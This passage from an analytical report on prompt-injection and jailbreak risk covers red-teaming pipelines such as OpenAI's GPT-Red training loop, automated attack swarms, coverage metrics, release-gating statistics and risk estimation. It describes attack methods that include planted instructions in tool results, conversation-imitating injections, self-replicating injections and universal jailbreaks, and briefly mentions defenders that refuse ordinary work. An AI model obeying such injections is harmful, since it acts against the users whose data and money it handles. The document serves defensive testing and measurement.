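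A program then generates variants of each new attack. Google uses some of them to retrain its filters and reserves others to test the retrained filters. Engineers also rewrite the instructions for defences that rely on a language model. Some defences, such as rules about which tools the assistant may use one after another, need only a change of settings, so Google can respond to an urgent threat before retraining.

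Finally, Google simulates the attacks from start to finish in products such as Gmail and Docs, once with the new defence and once without it. Because everything else stays the same, the difference in results measures what the defence adds. Gavish reports none of these differences.

How Google divides the variants between the training and test sets could affect the result. If ten rewordings of one attack are used for training and two more for testing, the filter may pass by recognising the attack it was trained on. Keeping every variant of some techniques out of training would make the test harder and better show how the filter handles new techniques.

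### Training an attacker and defenders together

OpenAI's GPT-Red, the model that attacked the office vending machine, learned by playing against other models. Wallace and colleagues describe a training loop with seven steps:

1. The program picks a task, such as a web search, and a defender model to carry it out.
2. It picks a place for the attack, usually the result of one tool call, and a goal, such as sending a password to an outside address.
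3. GPT-Red tries drafts on the defender, sees how it responds and submits a final attack.
4. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, for example by changing text that an outsider could not control.
5. The program inserts the attack, and the defender continues its task.
6. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task.
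7. Training adjusts the weights of both models, and the loop starts again.

The defender has to finish its task because it could otherwise learn to stop working whenever anything looked odd. In early experiments with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. OpenAI therefore used a varied group of defenders to make GPT-Red look for the particular weaknesses of each.

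OpenAI then repeated Gray Swan's injection contest on its own copy of the scenarios, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%, according to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-Red. The 13% is probably the success rate of a typical human attack, since contestants in the original event together broke even the most resistant model in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%). GPT-Red could also practise on the target before submitting. The comparison is good evidence that GPT-Red beats a typical human attack, but it doesn't show that it beats several hundred people working on the same problem. Wallace and colleagues note that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

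### What the 0.05% measures

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train its next model, GPT-5.6. According to the company's announcement, 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections succeeded against the resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a direct injection, the attacker writes to the model and tries to override higher-priority instructions, such as an operator's order never to reveal a PIN. The figure does not cover instructions planted in emails or web pages.

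OpenAI's other tests of GPT-5.6 give very different rates.

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% |
| Direct injections that imitate the model's own reasoning | 4.1% |
| GPT-Red's new indirect injections in the repeated contest | under 4% |
| Contestants' saved indirect injections | 0% |
| Indirect injections from sets held back from training | 11% to just under 50% |

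The sets in the last row were deliberately hard. For one, OpenAI ranked GPT-Red's attacks by strength, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. Other sets used types of task left out of the attack training, including all coding tasks. OpenAI also says that grading errors keep any model from a perfect score on some of these tests.

The 0.05% result is a real improvement against GPT-Red, but GPT-5.6 had trained against GPT-Red's attacks, while GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. Although the test settings were new to GPT-5.6, it had already encountered GPT-Red's usual methods of attack. The contestants' attacks came from an independent source, but they had been written for earlier models. Estimating how well GPT-5.6 would resist a new attacker requires new attacks from people or programs that had no part in its training.

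Google's results show how much the measured success rate can depend on the attacker. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), 16 copies of a model attacked together, sharing notes and their best attempts. In each of 100 scenarios, they tried to make the target use an unrelated and usually harmless tool. With up to 150 attempts per scenario, swarms built on weaker models succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon in at most about 3% of scenarios. A swarm built on Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 13%, and in 34% with up to 320 attempts. A developer that had tested only with the weaker swarms could have concluded that the problem was nearly solved. The target ran without its external defences, so these rates don't apply to the finished product.

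### Seven thousand attacks and a weaker defence

More successful attacks do not necessarily make better training material. In a November 2026 study, researchers from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology compared two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer. Both learn by trial and reward. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) designed PISmith to work without access to the target's weights.

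*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that researchers ran two attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 practice tasks against the small model Qwen3-4B. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks and tested both copies with three attacks that neither had seen.

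The copy trained on the larger collection did worse. The most effective of the three attacks hijacked it in 19 of 40 tasks (47.5%), compared with 11 of 40 (27.5%) for the other copy. If the two copies were equally robust and the results are treated as separate samples, a gap at least this large would still arise about one time in ten. But the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups the researchers tried, which makes chance a less likely explanation. They had chosen the 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them, so these percentages are not rates for ordinary use.

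The researchers think repetition is at least part of the cause. Once an attack tool finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that its task is already complete, it tends to keep reusing it. Both tools reward variety, but they measure it by differences in wording, and RL-Hammer could satisfy its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on thousands of such rewordings may learn to resist a few tricks and remain vulnerable to the rest. However, both collections added little new variety after the early part of training, so repetition may not fully explain why one was better than the other.

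The PIPETTE system sorts successful attacks by technique and gives the attacker an extra reward for finding a new one. It also trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request before taking it. Attackers that rewrote their injections about 250 times broke at most 10% of the 40 tasks on the three models tested this way. Because PIPETTE changes both the attacks and the agent's training, this result can't show how much of the improvement came from the variety of attacks.

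Training an automated attacker does not always make its attacks more repetitive. In one run reported in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), training raised the share of requests where the attacker succeeded on its first attempt from 4% to 42%, with no sign that its attacks had become less varied.

### Counting techniques

Suppose a tool finds 1,000 successful attacks, 950 of which use the same technique. After the developer blocks that technique, 95% of the saved attacks fail. The other techniques still work, though, and an attacker needs only one. Counting techniques instead of attacks would have shown that most of the techniques still worked.

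Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AutoPI*, turn this idea into a measure. They use a published list of 34 techniques in six classes and calculate

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{techniques with at least one successful attack}}{\text{all techniques on the list}}$$

The program writes an injection for each of 132 variants of these techniques and reworks those that fail. Against the open model Qwen3.6-35B, it found successful attacks for more than 90% of the techniques, while none of the three rival programs exceeded 65%. When each program had the same computing budget, however, one rival broke more tasks and had the highest attack success rate (ASR), despite covering fewer techniques.

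A test that leaves out a class of attack can only flatter the system. Let *R*<sub>c</sub> be the share of scenarios that survive an attacker restricted to class *c*. If *C* is the set of all classes and *S* the set that the tester tried, then

$$\min_{c\in S}R_c\;\ge\;\min_{c\in C}R_c$$

The two sides are equal only if the tester tried the class of attack to which the system is weakest, or one that works equally well. An attacker free to use any technique may still neglect a strong one. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but in only 36% when the attacker had to use injections that imitate a new turn in the conversation.

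Coverage counts only successes, so a low figure could mean that the system resists most techniques or that the attacker was bad at them. A release report should give the number of attempts as well as successes for each technique.

### Deciding whether to release a change

Existing tools automate part of this testing. Promptfoo's *Detecting Model Drift with Red Teaming* explains how to run the same tests every day, generate new ones every week or month, and block a release automatically. Its example blocks any version with an attack success rate above 15%, so that rule alone would allow an update that raised the rate from 1% to 14%. The example also generates only ten tests for each type of weakness. Even if all ten attacks failed, the true success rate could be as high as 26%.

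A better procedure compares the new version with the old one and depends on what has changed.

| Change | Replay | Attack afresh | Test end to end | Stop the release if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New weights | All saved attacks, including failed ones | Both versions, technique by technique | The main features, with each defence on and off | The ASR may have risen by more than a limit set in advance, or a serious attack newly works |
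| New connected tool | Saved attacks that could make use of the tool | The text the tool returns and the actions it allows | Every route from untrusted text to the new actions | One confirmed attack can cause serious harm without the user's approval |
| Edited system instruction | All saved attacks, with the old and new wording | The rule that changed and any rules that depend on it | Ordinary tasks as well as attacks | A serious attack newly works, or the assistant refuses too many ordinary requests |

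New weights need the widest search because training can change behaviour unintentionally. Damianakis and Psounis cite a case at Anthropic in which training a model to recognise injections in tool results made early versions more likely to obey instructions in text a user had pasted. Testing only tool results would have shown the improvement but missed this side effect.

The tester should use the same attacker, number of attempts and starting notes for both versions. When Kurakin and colleagues gave their strongest swarm a fixed set of notes, it broke Gemini 3.8 Flash in 66% of scenarios within 150 attempts. When it started with no notes but recorded each success for use in later scenarios, it broke the model in 95%. If the attacker kept such notes from the old version when attacking the new one, the tester could mistake the attacker's progress for a regression in the model.

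The limit on the ASR should take account of chance. If the old and new versions have measured rates of *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> on *n* independent tasks each, the upper 95% bound on the increase is approximately

$$(p_2-p_1)+1.645\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

Suppose the developer will accept an increase of up to two percentage points, and the measured attack success rate rises from 2.0% to 2.6%. With 500 tasks, the upper bound on the increase is 2.2 points, so the release should wait for more testing, which could justify going ahead if 1,000 tasks gave the same rates and lowered the bound to 1.7 points. This rule prevents a developer from getting a release through by running too few tests to notice a problem. The approximation used to calculate the bound is poor when only a few attacks succeed, so an exact method is safer in that case.

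A new tool requires a different test, because it can make each successful attack more damaging without changing the attack success rate (ASR). If an assistant gains the ability to send payments, the tester should place prompt injections in every source it reads, including those it could already read, such as email, and check whether any of them triggers a payment. If one does, a low average ASR does not justify the release. The developer can restrict the tool, require the user's approval for each payment, and repeat the test.

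A small edit to a model's instructions can have a large effect on how often attacks succeed. In the calendar scenario, Shi and colleagues added a warning to the end of Gemini 2.0's prompt telling it not to expose private information. The warning cut TAP's success rate from 100% to 10.8%, even though the attacker adapted to it. Another defence, which placed its advice and examples before the untrusted text, helped much less against replayed attacks. Moving or deleting a paragraph to tidy the prompt could therefore undo most of the protection. The warning could also stop the assistant from sharing information when the user wants it to, so the test should include ordinary tasks.

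If several changes go out together, the developer should test the final combination, because a new tool and a new instruction that are harmless separately may be harmful together. The developer should also keep the old version available, because testing will miss some regressions. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list having no way to return to an earlier version among the weaknesses of deployed systems.

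### Missing tools

Lists of techniques cover only what people have already thought of. AutoPI also tries the techniques on its list one at a time, while attacks written by people usually combine them. The median human-written example used three. The 34 techniques can form 5,984 sets of three, too many to test each thoroughly after every release. Images and long conversations add more possibilities, and Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less training on both.

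Judges also need to stay the same from one release to the next. Where possible, a program should check what the agent did, as in Google's email test, because it is easy to verify whether the agent sent a passport number. But such checks can miss partial successes. In Kurakin and colleagues' test, an agent that used the tool the attacker wanted but got one number wrong would count as having resisted. Other outcomes, such as whether an agent hid its actions from the user, still need a person or a model to judge them. If the judge model changes, the tester has to rescore the old version's answers too. Even small judging errors matter when failure rates are very low. A judge that wrongly reported one success in 2,000 attempts would produce a failure rate of 0.05% for a model that never failed.

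Realistic copies of live systems are scarce. GPT-Red had a close simulation of the vending machine, but a company assistant is harder to copy because it may connect to years of email, thousands of documents and software from several suppliers. Google's published email and calendar tests stop after one extra action, so they would miss an attack that takes several steps or spreads. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that simulated agents copied injections into their own emails and files, where other agents could read them. A test with one agent and one altered document would count such an attack as a single success.

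The computing power and money that adaptive tests require limit how often developers can run them. Kurakin and colleagues allowed up to 32,000 attempts on each target, and OpenAI used about as much computing power on GPT-Red as on the final training stage of its recent main models. AutoPI needs less. At 0.6 seconds of processor time per attempt, its full search of 949 scenarios against Qwen3.6-35B would take at most 84 hours on one graphics processor, which is practical before a major release but not before every edit to an instruction. Damianakis and Psounis left out the strongest commercial models because attacking them would have exceeded their budget.

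Outsiders can't easily compare the results. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private so that criminals cannot use it, and Kurakin and colleagues say that almost no adaptive attackers are available to test a new model. They name Prompt Siren as the only reproducible open-source attacker, although Damianakis and Psounis ran three others and have released their own. Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) say in *PIArena* that defences are also hard to compare reliably because there is no common testing platform.

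Publishing every automated attacker would help criminals as well as testers. An independent laboratory could instead keep one private and run it on several companies' models, using the same scenarios, judge and number of attempts. It could publish the attack success rates and the techniques it tried without releasing any working attacks. The laboratory would have to keep improving the attacker and retest earlier models after each improvement, or the rates would soon stop being comparable.

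## From test results to an estimate of risk

Multiplying attempts, success rate and average harm gives an expected loss, but only if somebody can put a number on each of them.

### An invented month

Suppose a company's assistant reads 100 million web pages a month. If 8 pages per million carry an injection, the rate that Khodayari and colleagues found in a public archive, the assistant reads 800 of them. Suppose also that 10% of those are malicious and that 1% of the malicious ones succeed. Then

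$$100{,}000{,}000\times\frac{8}{1{,}000{,}000}\times 0.10\times 0.01=0.8$$

successes a month. Only the 8 per million comes from a measurement, and even that is a rough fit, because assistants don't pick pages at random from an archive. The other three inputs are invented.

| Input changed | From | To | Successes a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages read | 100 million | 1 billion | 8 |
| Pages with an injection | 8 per million | 80 per million | 8 |
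| Malicious share | 10% | 1% | 0.08 |
| Success rate of malicious injections | 1% | 50% | 40 |

Each of these changes is plausible. The archive search looked for known phrases, so it could have missed nine injections in ten. About 1% of the injections the same team collected were attempts to run commands or extract secrets. Contestants' successful attacks on Claude and GPT models worked again about 50% of the time when the organisers of Gray Swan's injection contest reran them.

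The company knows how many pages its assistant reads, but each of the other three inputs could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. If all three were wrong by that much in the same direction, the estimate could be as low as 0.0008 or as high as 800 successes a month. Independent errors rarely all point the same way, so a fairer range multiplies and divides the central estimate by about 10<sup>√3</sup>, or 54. This gives 0.015 to 43 successes a month, which is still too wide a range for the company to know whether it has a problem.

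The harm from each successful attack is also unknown. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 successful attacks cost $100 each and the other costs $10 million. The average cost is about $10,100, so at 0.8 successful attacks a month, the expected cost is about $8,080 a month. Nearly all of that comes from the $10 million attack, which would happen about once a century, so several years without one would be little evidence against the estimate.

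### Attackers who choose their target

The multiplication assumes that an assistant encounters injections by chance. If an attacker emails one chosen company, the number of web pages its assistant reads doesn't affect the risk. A better calculation counts campaigns. If five attackers a year each send 100 emails, and each email independently has a 1% chance of success, each campaign has a 63% chance of at least one success, and the company should expect about three successful campaigns a year. Real emails from one attacker would probably succeed or fail together more often than independent ones, which is why forecasts for repeated attempts matter here.

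The multiplication also holds the number of attacks fixed when the success rate changes. If attacks start to pay, more people will try them. Let *s* be the success rate, and suppose the number of attempts grows in proportion to *s*<sup>e</sup>. Then

$$\text{successes}\propto s^{\,1+e}$$

Raising *s* from 1% to 10% multiplies successes by ten if *e* = 0, as in the simple calculation. If *e* = 1, it multiplies them by 100, so 0.8 successes a month become 80. The same effect can help defenders, since a defence that cuts the success rate to a tenth might cut successes to a hundredth. Estimating *e* would require counts of attempts from several periods with different success rates. Attackers may also respond to a rumour about the success rate, or to an advert, before any count shows a change.

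### From effort to expected harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) starts from the attacker's effort. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one concerns novices with less than $30,000 to spend who would use an AI assistant to cause large-scale harm.

The developer first has experts write a representative set of harmful requests. Red-teamers then try to get the assistant to fulfil them, and the developer records how many requests each red-teamer has got fulfilled after each hour of work. Banning accounts would waste the red-teamers' time, so the system only reports when it would have banned one. The developer then adds the time each ban would have taken to overcome, which a separate team estimates by trying to get round the identity checks. This gives a curve for each red-teamer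 showing how long it takes to evade the safeguards for any number of requests.

The second step turns time into risk. If *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* the average damage from a success, *f*<sub>T</sub>(*t*) the distribution of how long people persist, and *p*(*t*) the chance that someone who persists for time *t* succeeds, the expected annual harm is

$$R=aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt$$

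The developer calculates this with the safeguarded assistant and again with no assistant at all, and the difference is the harm the assistant adds. (The paper prints the curve for an assistant without safeguards in the no-assistant formula, which must be a slip.) Safeguards enter by delaying the attacker. If a novice makes *Q* requests a day, and evading the safeguards for *r* requests takes an extra time *E*(*r*), then

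$$p_{\text{safeguarded}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{unsafeguarded}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

In an invented example, 50 novices a year make an attempt, and anyone who finishes the work has a 10% chance of success. The work takes 30 days with an assistant that has no safeguards and 120 days without an assistant. If the assistant has safeguards, evading them adds 60 days to the 30.

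| Situation | Days needed | Share who persist that long | Successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 120 | 1% | 0.05 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 30 | 20% | 1.00 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 90 | 2% | 0.10 |

The assistant adds 0.95 successes a year without safeguards and 0.05 with them. But if 5% of novices would persist for 90 days, rather than 2%, the last row becomes 0.25 and the added risk with safeguards is 0.20, four times as high. We could not tell from red-team results which percentage is correct.

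That makes persistence one of the weakest inputs, along with the number of attempts and the damage. All three come from surveys of experts, while the testing measures only the delay. The number of attempts and the damage cancel out when calculating the share of the added risk that the safeguards remove. In the example, that share is 95%, or 79% if more people persist, however many novices there are. A developer can therefore defend a claim about the share of risk removed more easily than a claim about the absolute level of risk.

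Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions and admit that some are false, though they say a developer can make all of them conservative. One assumption is that the number of attempts per year is fixed. To make it conservative, the developer would have to guess how many people a well-publicised jailbreak might encourage to try.

The estimate is supposed to change after release. Red-teamers keep testing, search the internet for new jailbreaks and may buy them on black markets, as a real attacker could. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. In one simulation, a jailbreak that defeated all the safeguards took three months to push the risk over the limit, because novices needed that long to make use of it. The one-month period is arbitrary and would be far too long for a prompt injection that makes an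 agent send money within seconds. Clymer and colleagues say their method suits harms that take many requests over days or weeks, and they leave faster harms as an open problem.

### Seven hours of an expert's time

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) contains the kind of measurement this method needs. The institute's testers compared two leading systems released six months apart, looking in each for a universal jailbreak (one that works across a range of forbidden requests) for biological misuse. This took an expert 10 minutes on the first system and more than seven hours on the second, roughly a 40-fold increase. The testers have found a universal jailbreak in every system they have examined.

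The 40-fold figure partly reflects what was already public. In the first test the expert found and exploited a known weakness, while in the second the expert had to develop a new attack. If somebody had published the second jailbreak the next day, the time needed might have fallen back to minutes even though the system hadn't changed.

The effort needed to jailbreak a single model also varies with the type of harmful request. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Quoting only the first figure would make the model look much better defended than it is.

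Seven hours is short compared with the two weeks that Clymer and colleagues set as the minimum for a serious attempt. Most of that time is also spent only once, because a universal jailbreak makes later requests easy until the developer blocks it. A seven-hour delay alone would deter few people willing to work for months, so the protection has to come from bans, quick repairs and the novice's lack of skill. The AI Security Institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its expert, but gives no figure.

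Its testers have also had help that attackers lack. In an account of their work together, OpenAI says it gave them unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, models with some protections removed, and access to the reasoning of its internal safety monitors. An equally skilled outsider would presumably have taken longer.

More recent results are less precise. Penligent, a security vendor, reports from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 that the AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before release, some within hours. OpenAI fixed those jailbreaks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (1 December 2026) covers tests with the cyber safeguards switched off, so it can't show how long they would have withstood attack.

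The research organisation FAR.AI measures effort in money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares four models and finds that the cost of a reliable jailbreak varies more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. This is consistent with the institute's results for GPT-5.6, because OpenAI had fixed the reported attacks and FAR.AI may have had less access. But $14,000 is less than half the budget that Clymer and colleagues allow a novice, so the result doesn't settle whether a novice could afford a jailbreak.

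These measurements also depend on developers' cooperation. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, September 2026) reported that the institute might not get to test the two companies' next models. A risk estimate that needs new expert times after every release would then have to rely on old ones.

### Rating feasibility first

Ordinary cybersecurity assessments often do not use a numerical probability. *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks* (Hamon and Junklewitz, 2023), a paper from the European Commission's research centre, proposes assessing attacks on AI within that practice. An assessor considers the system's weaknesses and the possible damage, and separately considers the attackers, including how feasible the attack is for them. Feasibility has two parts. Reproducibility is whether someone can rebuild the attack from its published description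 or code. Applicability is whether the attack then works outside the conditions its inventors chose.

GRAPHITE is a published method for making stickers that cause a classifier to misread traffic signs. It assumes that the attacker knows everything about the classifier. Rebuilding the attack took considerable work because the paper left out some settings and the public code had faults. The rebuilt version fooled the classifier in 75.37% of simulated viewing conditions, close to the 77.53% for the original code. With a different set of simulated conditions, the rebuilt version's rate fell to 54.97%, which suggests that the stickers were partly tailored to the conditions used to design them.

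The attack did worse in the tests of applicability. One baseline success rate of 70% fell to 23% when the simulation changed the perspective, and to between 7% and 18% when it combined several changes. In a laboratory test with a real STOP sign, moving the camera slightly could determine whether the sticker worked. Hamon and Junklewitz conclude that such attacks currently require substantial skill and resources, which lowers the threat rating.

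An attack can rate high on one part and low on the other. Wang and colleagues reproduced three sign attacks well, but most of them failed on real cars. A prompt injection is trivial to reproduce, so its rating depends almost entirely on whether it still works on the current system.

Reproducibility is also the part of the rating most likely to go out of date, because somebody may release working code. AI has made attacks easier to rebuild too. The AI Security Institute found that by mid-2025, leading models could complete more than 40% of software tasks that take a person an hour. If an attack was judged unlikely in 2023 because its code was missing, that judgement should therefore be reassessed.

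Hamon and Junklewitz give no formula for turning feasibility into a probability, and they say that a lack of meaningful measures and test data often rules out numerical analysis. Their approach is better for deciding which attacks are worth an expensive product test than for estimating how much loss to expect.

### When a sturdier model costs too much

Even an attack that works may not justify changing the model. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) argues that most companies have no immediate need for robust models, which attackers can't reliably manipulate. Training a robust model can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing as training a standard one, and the robust model usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

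Their break-even calculation leaves out the training bill at first. Let *A* be the ordinary model's accuracy, *z* the accuracy lost by making it robust, and *p* the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary mistake costs *c*<sub>n</sub> and a successful attack costs *c*<sub>a</sub>. Suppose every attack beats the ordinary model, while the robust model errs on attacks only as often as on anything else. The two models then cost the same when

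$$c_n(1-p)(1-A)+c_a p=(1-A+z)\left[c_n(1-p)+c_a p\right]$$

which gives

$$z=A\,\frac{c_a p}{c_n(1-p)+c_a p}$$

With 95% accuracy, equal costs and 1% of inputs being attacks, the robust model is worth having only if it loses less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. At 8 attacks per million inputs, that limit falls to 0.0008 points. Few robust models would stay within it, and including the cost of training lowers it further.

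Raff and colleagues also find that cheaper changes to the surrounding system would often have worked better. In one case, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a Chinese tax office's facial recognition check and obtained $77 million with fraudulent invoices. Registering people in person and giving them a cryptographic key would have addressed the problem more directly than making the facial recognition harder to fool.

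They rate only two of the nine combinations of attack and attacker knowledge in their table as both realistic and best countered with a robust model. In both, an attacker with limited knowledge tries to make the model misread an input. But the values in the table reflect their own judgement. They treat poisoning as unrealistic partly because an attacker would have to alter a great deal of data. That assumption looks less safe as a general rule now that Souly and colleagues have poisoned large language models with 250 documents.

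The argument has exceptions even if we accept its premises. Governments, banks and companies that supply models for other companies' products face attackers with more resources or more to gain. Attackers will also target the model once a company has closed the easier routes, so Raff and colleagues want every company to include robustness in its long-term plans.

The argument is harder to apply to agents that can act, because a successful attack can do far more harm than an ordinary mistake. If an ordinary mistake spoils a summary and an attack empties an account, *c*<sub>a</sub> might be 100,000 times *c*<sub>n</sub>. At 8 attacks per million inputs, the break-even loss of accuracy then rises from 0.0008 points to 42. The AI Security Institute reports that people increasingly trust agents with high-stakes tasks such as transferring assets. Bengio and colleagues write that more autonomous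 systems work in more varied settings, where safeguards developed in training may fail.

Not every agent needs a robust model, even if someone could build one. Requiring the user's approval for each payment may remove most of the danger with less effort, and Raff and colleagues prefer this kind of restriction outside the model. But an operator can't conclude that an agent's risk is small just because attacks are rare. An operator that neither strengthens the model nor limits its permissions must also show that the possible damage is small.

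### What monitoring has to supply

Most of the missing inputs can only come from products in use.

| Input | What tests can supply | What records of live use must add |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Little | Pages, emails and tool results read, by source and system version |
| Attempts | Little | Attacks flagged, plus random checks of what was not flagged |
| Success | ASR and ASR@N on test tasks | Whether the agent acted, and if not, what stopped it |
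| Effort | Expert hours or cost | Failures, accounts and time before each success |
| Harm | The action a simulated agent took | Losses, people affected and time until discovery |

Bengio and colleagues note that operators can monitor hardware, prompts, a model's internal computations and its outputs. To estimate risk, an operator also has to count uneventful uses, because a hundred reported injections in a million emails is a rate a thousand times higher than a hundred in a billion.

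Random checks help with attacks that nobody flagged. Raff and colleagues recommend having people carefully examine a random sample of a model's decisions, which gives an upper bound on the share that could be attacks. A low bound requires a large sample. If 3,000 randomly chosen pages contain no attack, the 95% upper bound is 0.1%, which would still allow 100,000 attacks among the 100 million pages in the invented month. Lowering the bound to 8 per million would take about 375,000 pages with no attacks. An operator can reduce the number of checks needed by sampling more heavily from risky sources, such as email from strangers, and weighting the results to match the real traffic.

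The operator also has to know what share of successful attacks its monitoring would miss. If the estimate of 0.8 successes a month is right and successes occur independently, six months should bring 4.8 on average, and the chance of none is about 0.8%. Six months with no detected successes would therefore be good evidence that the estimate was too high, if the monitoring caught everything. If it caught only one success in ten, there would be a 62% chance of detecting none in six months even if the estimate were right, so detecting none would be almost no evidence against it. Operators could measure the share missed by planting harmless attacks in their own systems and counting how many the monitors report.

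Incident reports need to include the system's version and permissions, the number of failed attempts, the defence that should have worked, and how long the attack went unnoticed. News stories usually leave these details out, but the Cline post-mortem supplied many of them. Reports of attacks that a later safeguard stopped would be just as useful, because they show how much the system depends on that safeguard.

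### The case against putting a number on it

One could object that this method presents guesses as measurements. "0.8 successes a month" sounds like something a company counted, but Clymer and colleagues call their own method a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". A developer who wants to release a product could also choose inputs that bring the estimate under the limit, and an outsider would have trouble proving any of them wrong. Always choosing the most cautious value causes constant alarms over safe products, which teaches people to ignore them.

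A developer cannot avoid making an estimate. Suppose the company with the hypothetical assistant could prevent nearly all successful attacks by spending $50,000 a month on an approval step, and decides not to. If it is acting on cost alone, it is assuming that the attacks cost less than $50,000 a month. At 0.8 successes a month, that means an average loss below $62,500 per success. If the company writes this figure down, someone from the fraud department can object that it is too low.

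The reply is right that a judgement exists, but that doesn't make the number accurate. A report should give the full range of 0.015 to 43 successes a month, mark the invented inputs, and never give 0.8 alone. The range may still be enough to make the decision. At an average loss of $100 per success, even 43 successes would cost $4,300 a month, and the approval step would not pay for itself. At $10,100 per success, the cost could be anywhere from about $150 to $434,000 a month, so the company would need better evidence before it could decide on the basis of cost.

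The calculation then shows which evidence is worth collecting. Testing the assistant against a few hundred new malicious injections might narrow the estimate of the success rate within a week, but waiting to observe the once-a-century loss would take far too long. It makes more sense to cap that loss, for example by limiting how much money the agent can move in a day, than to keep refining its probability.
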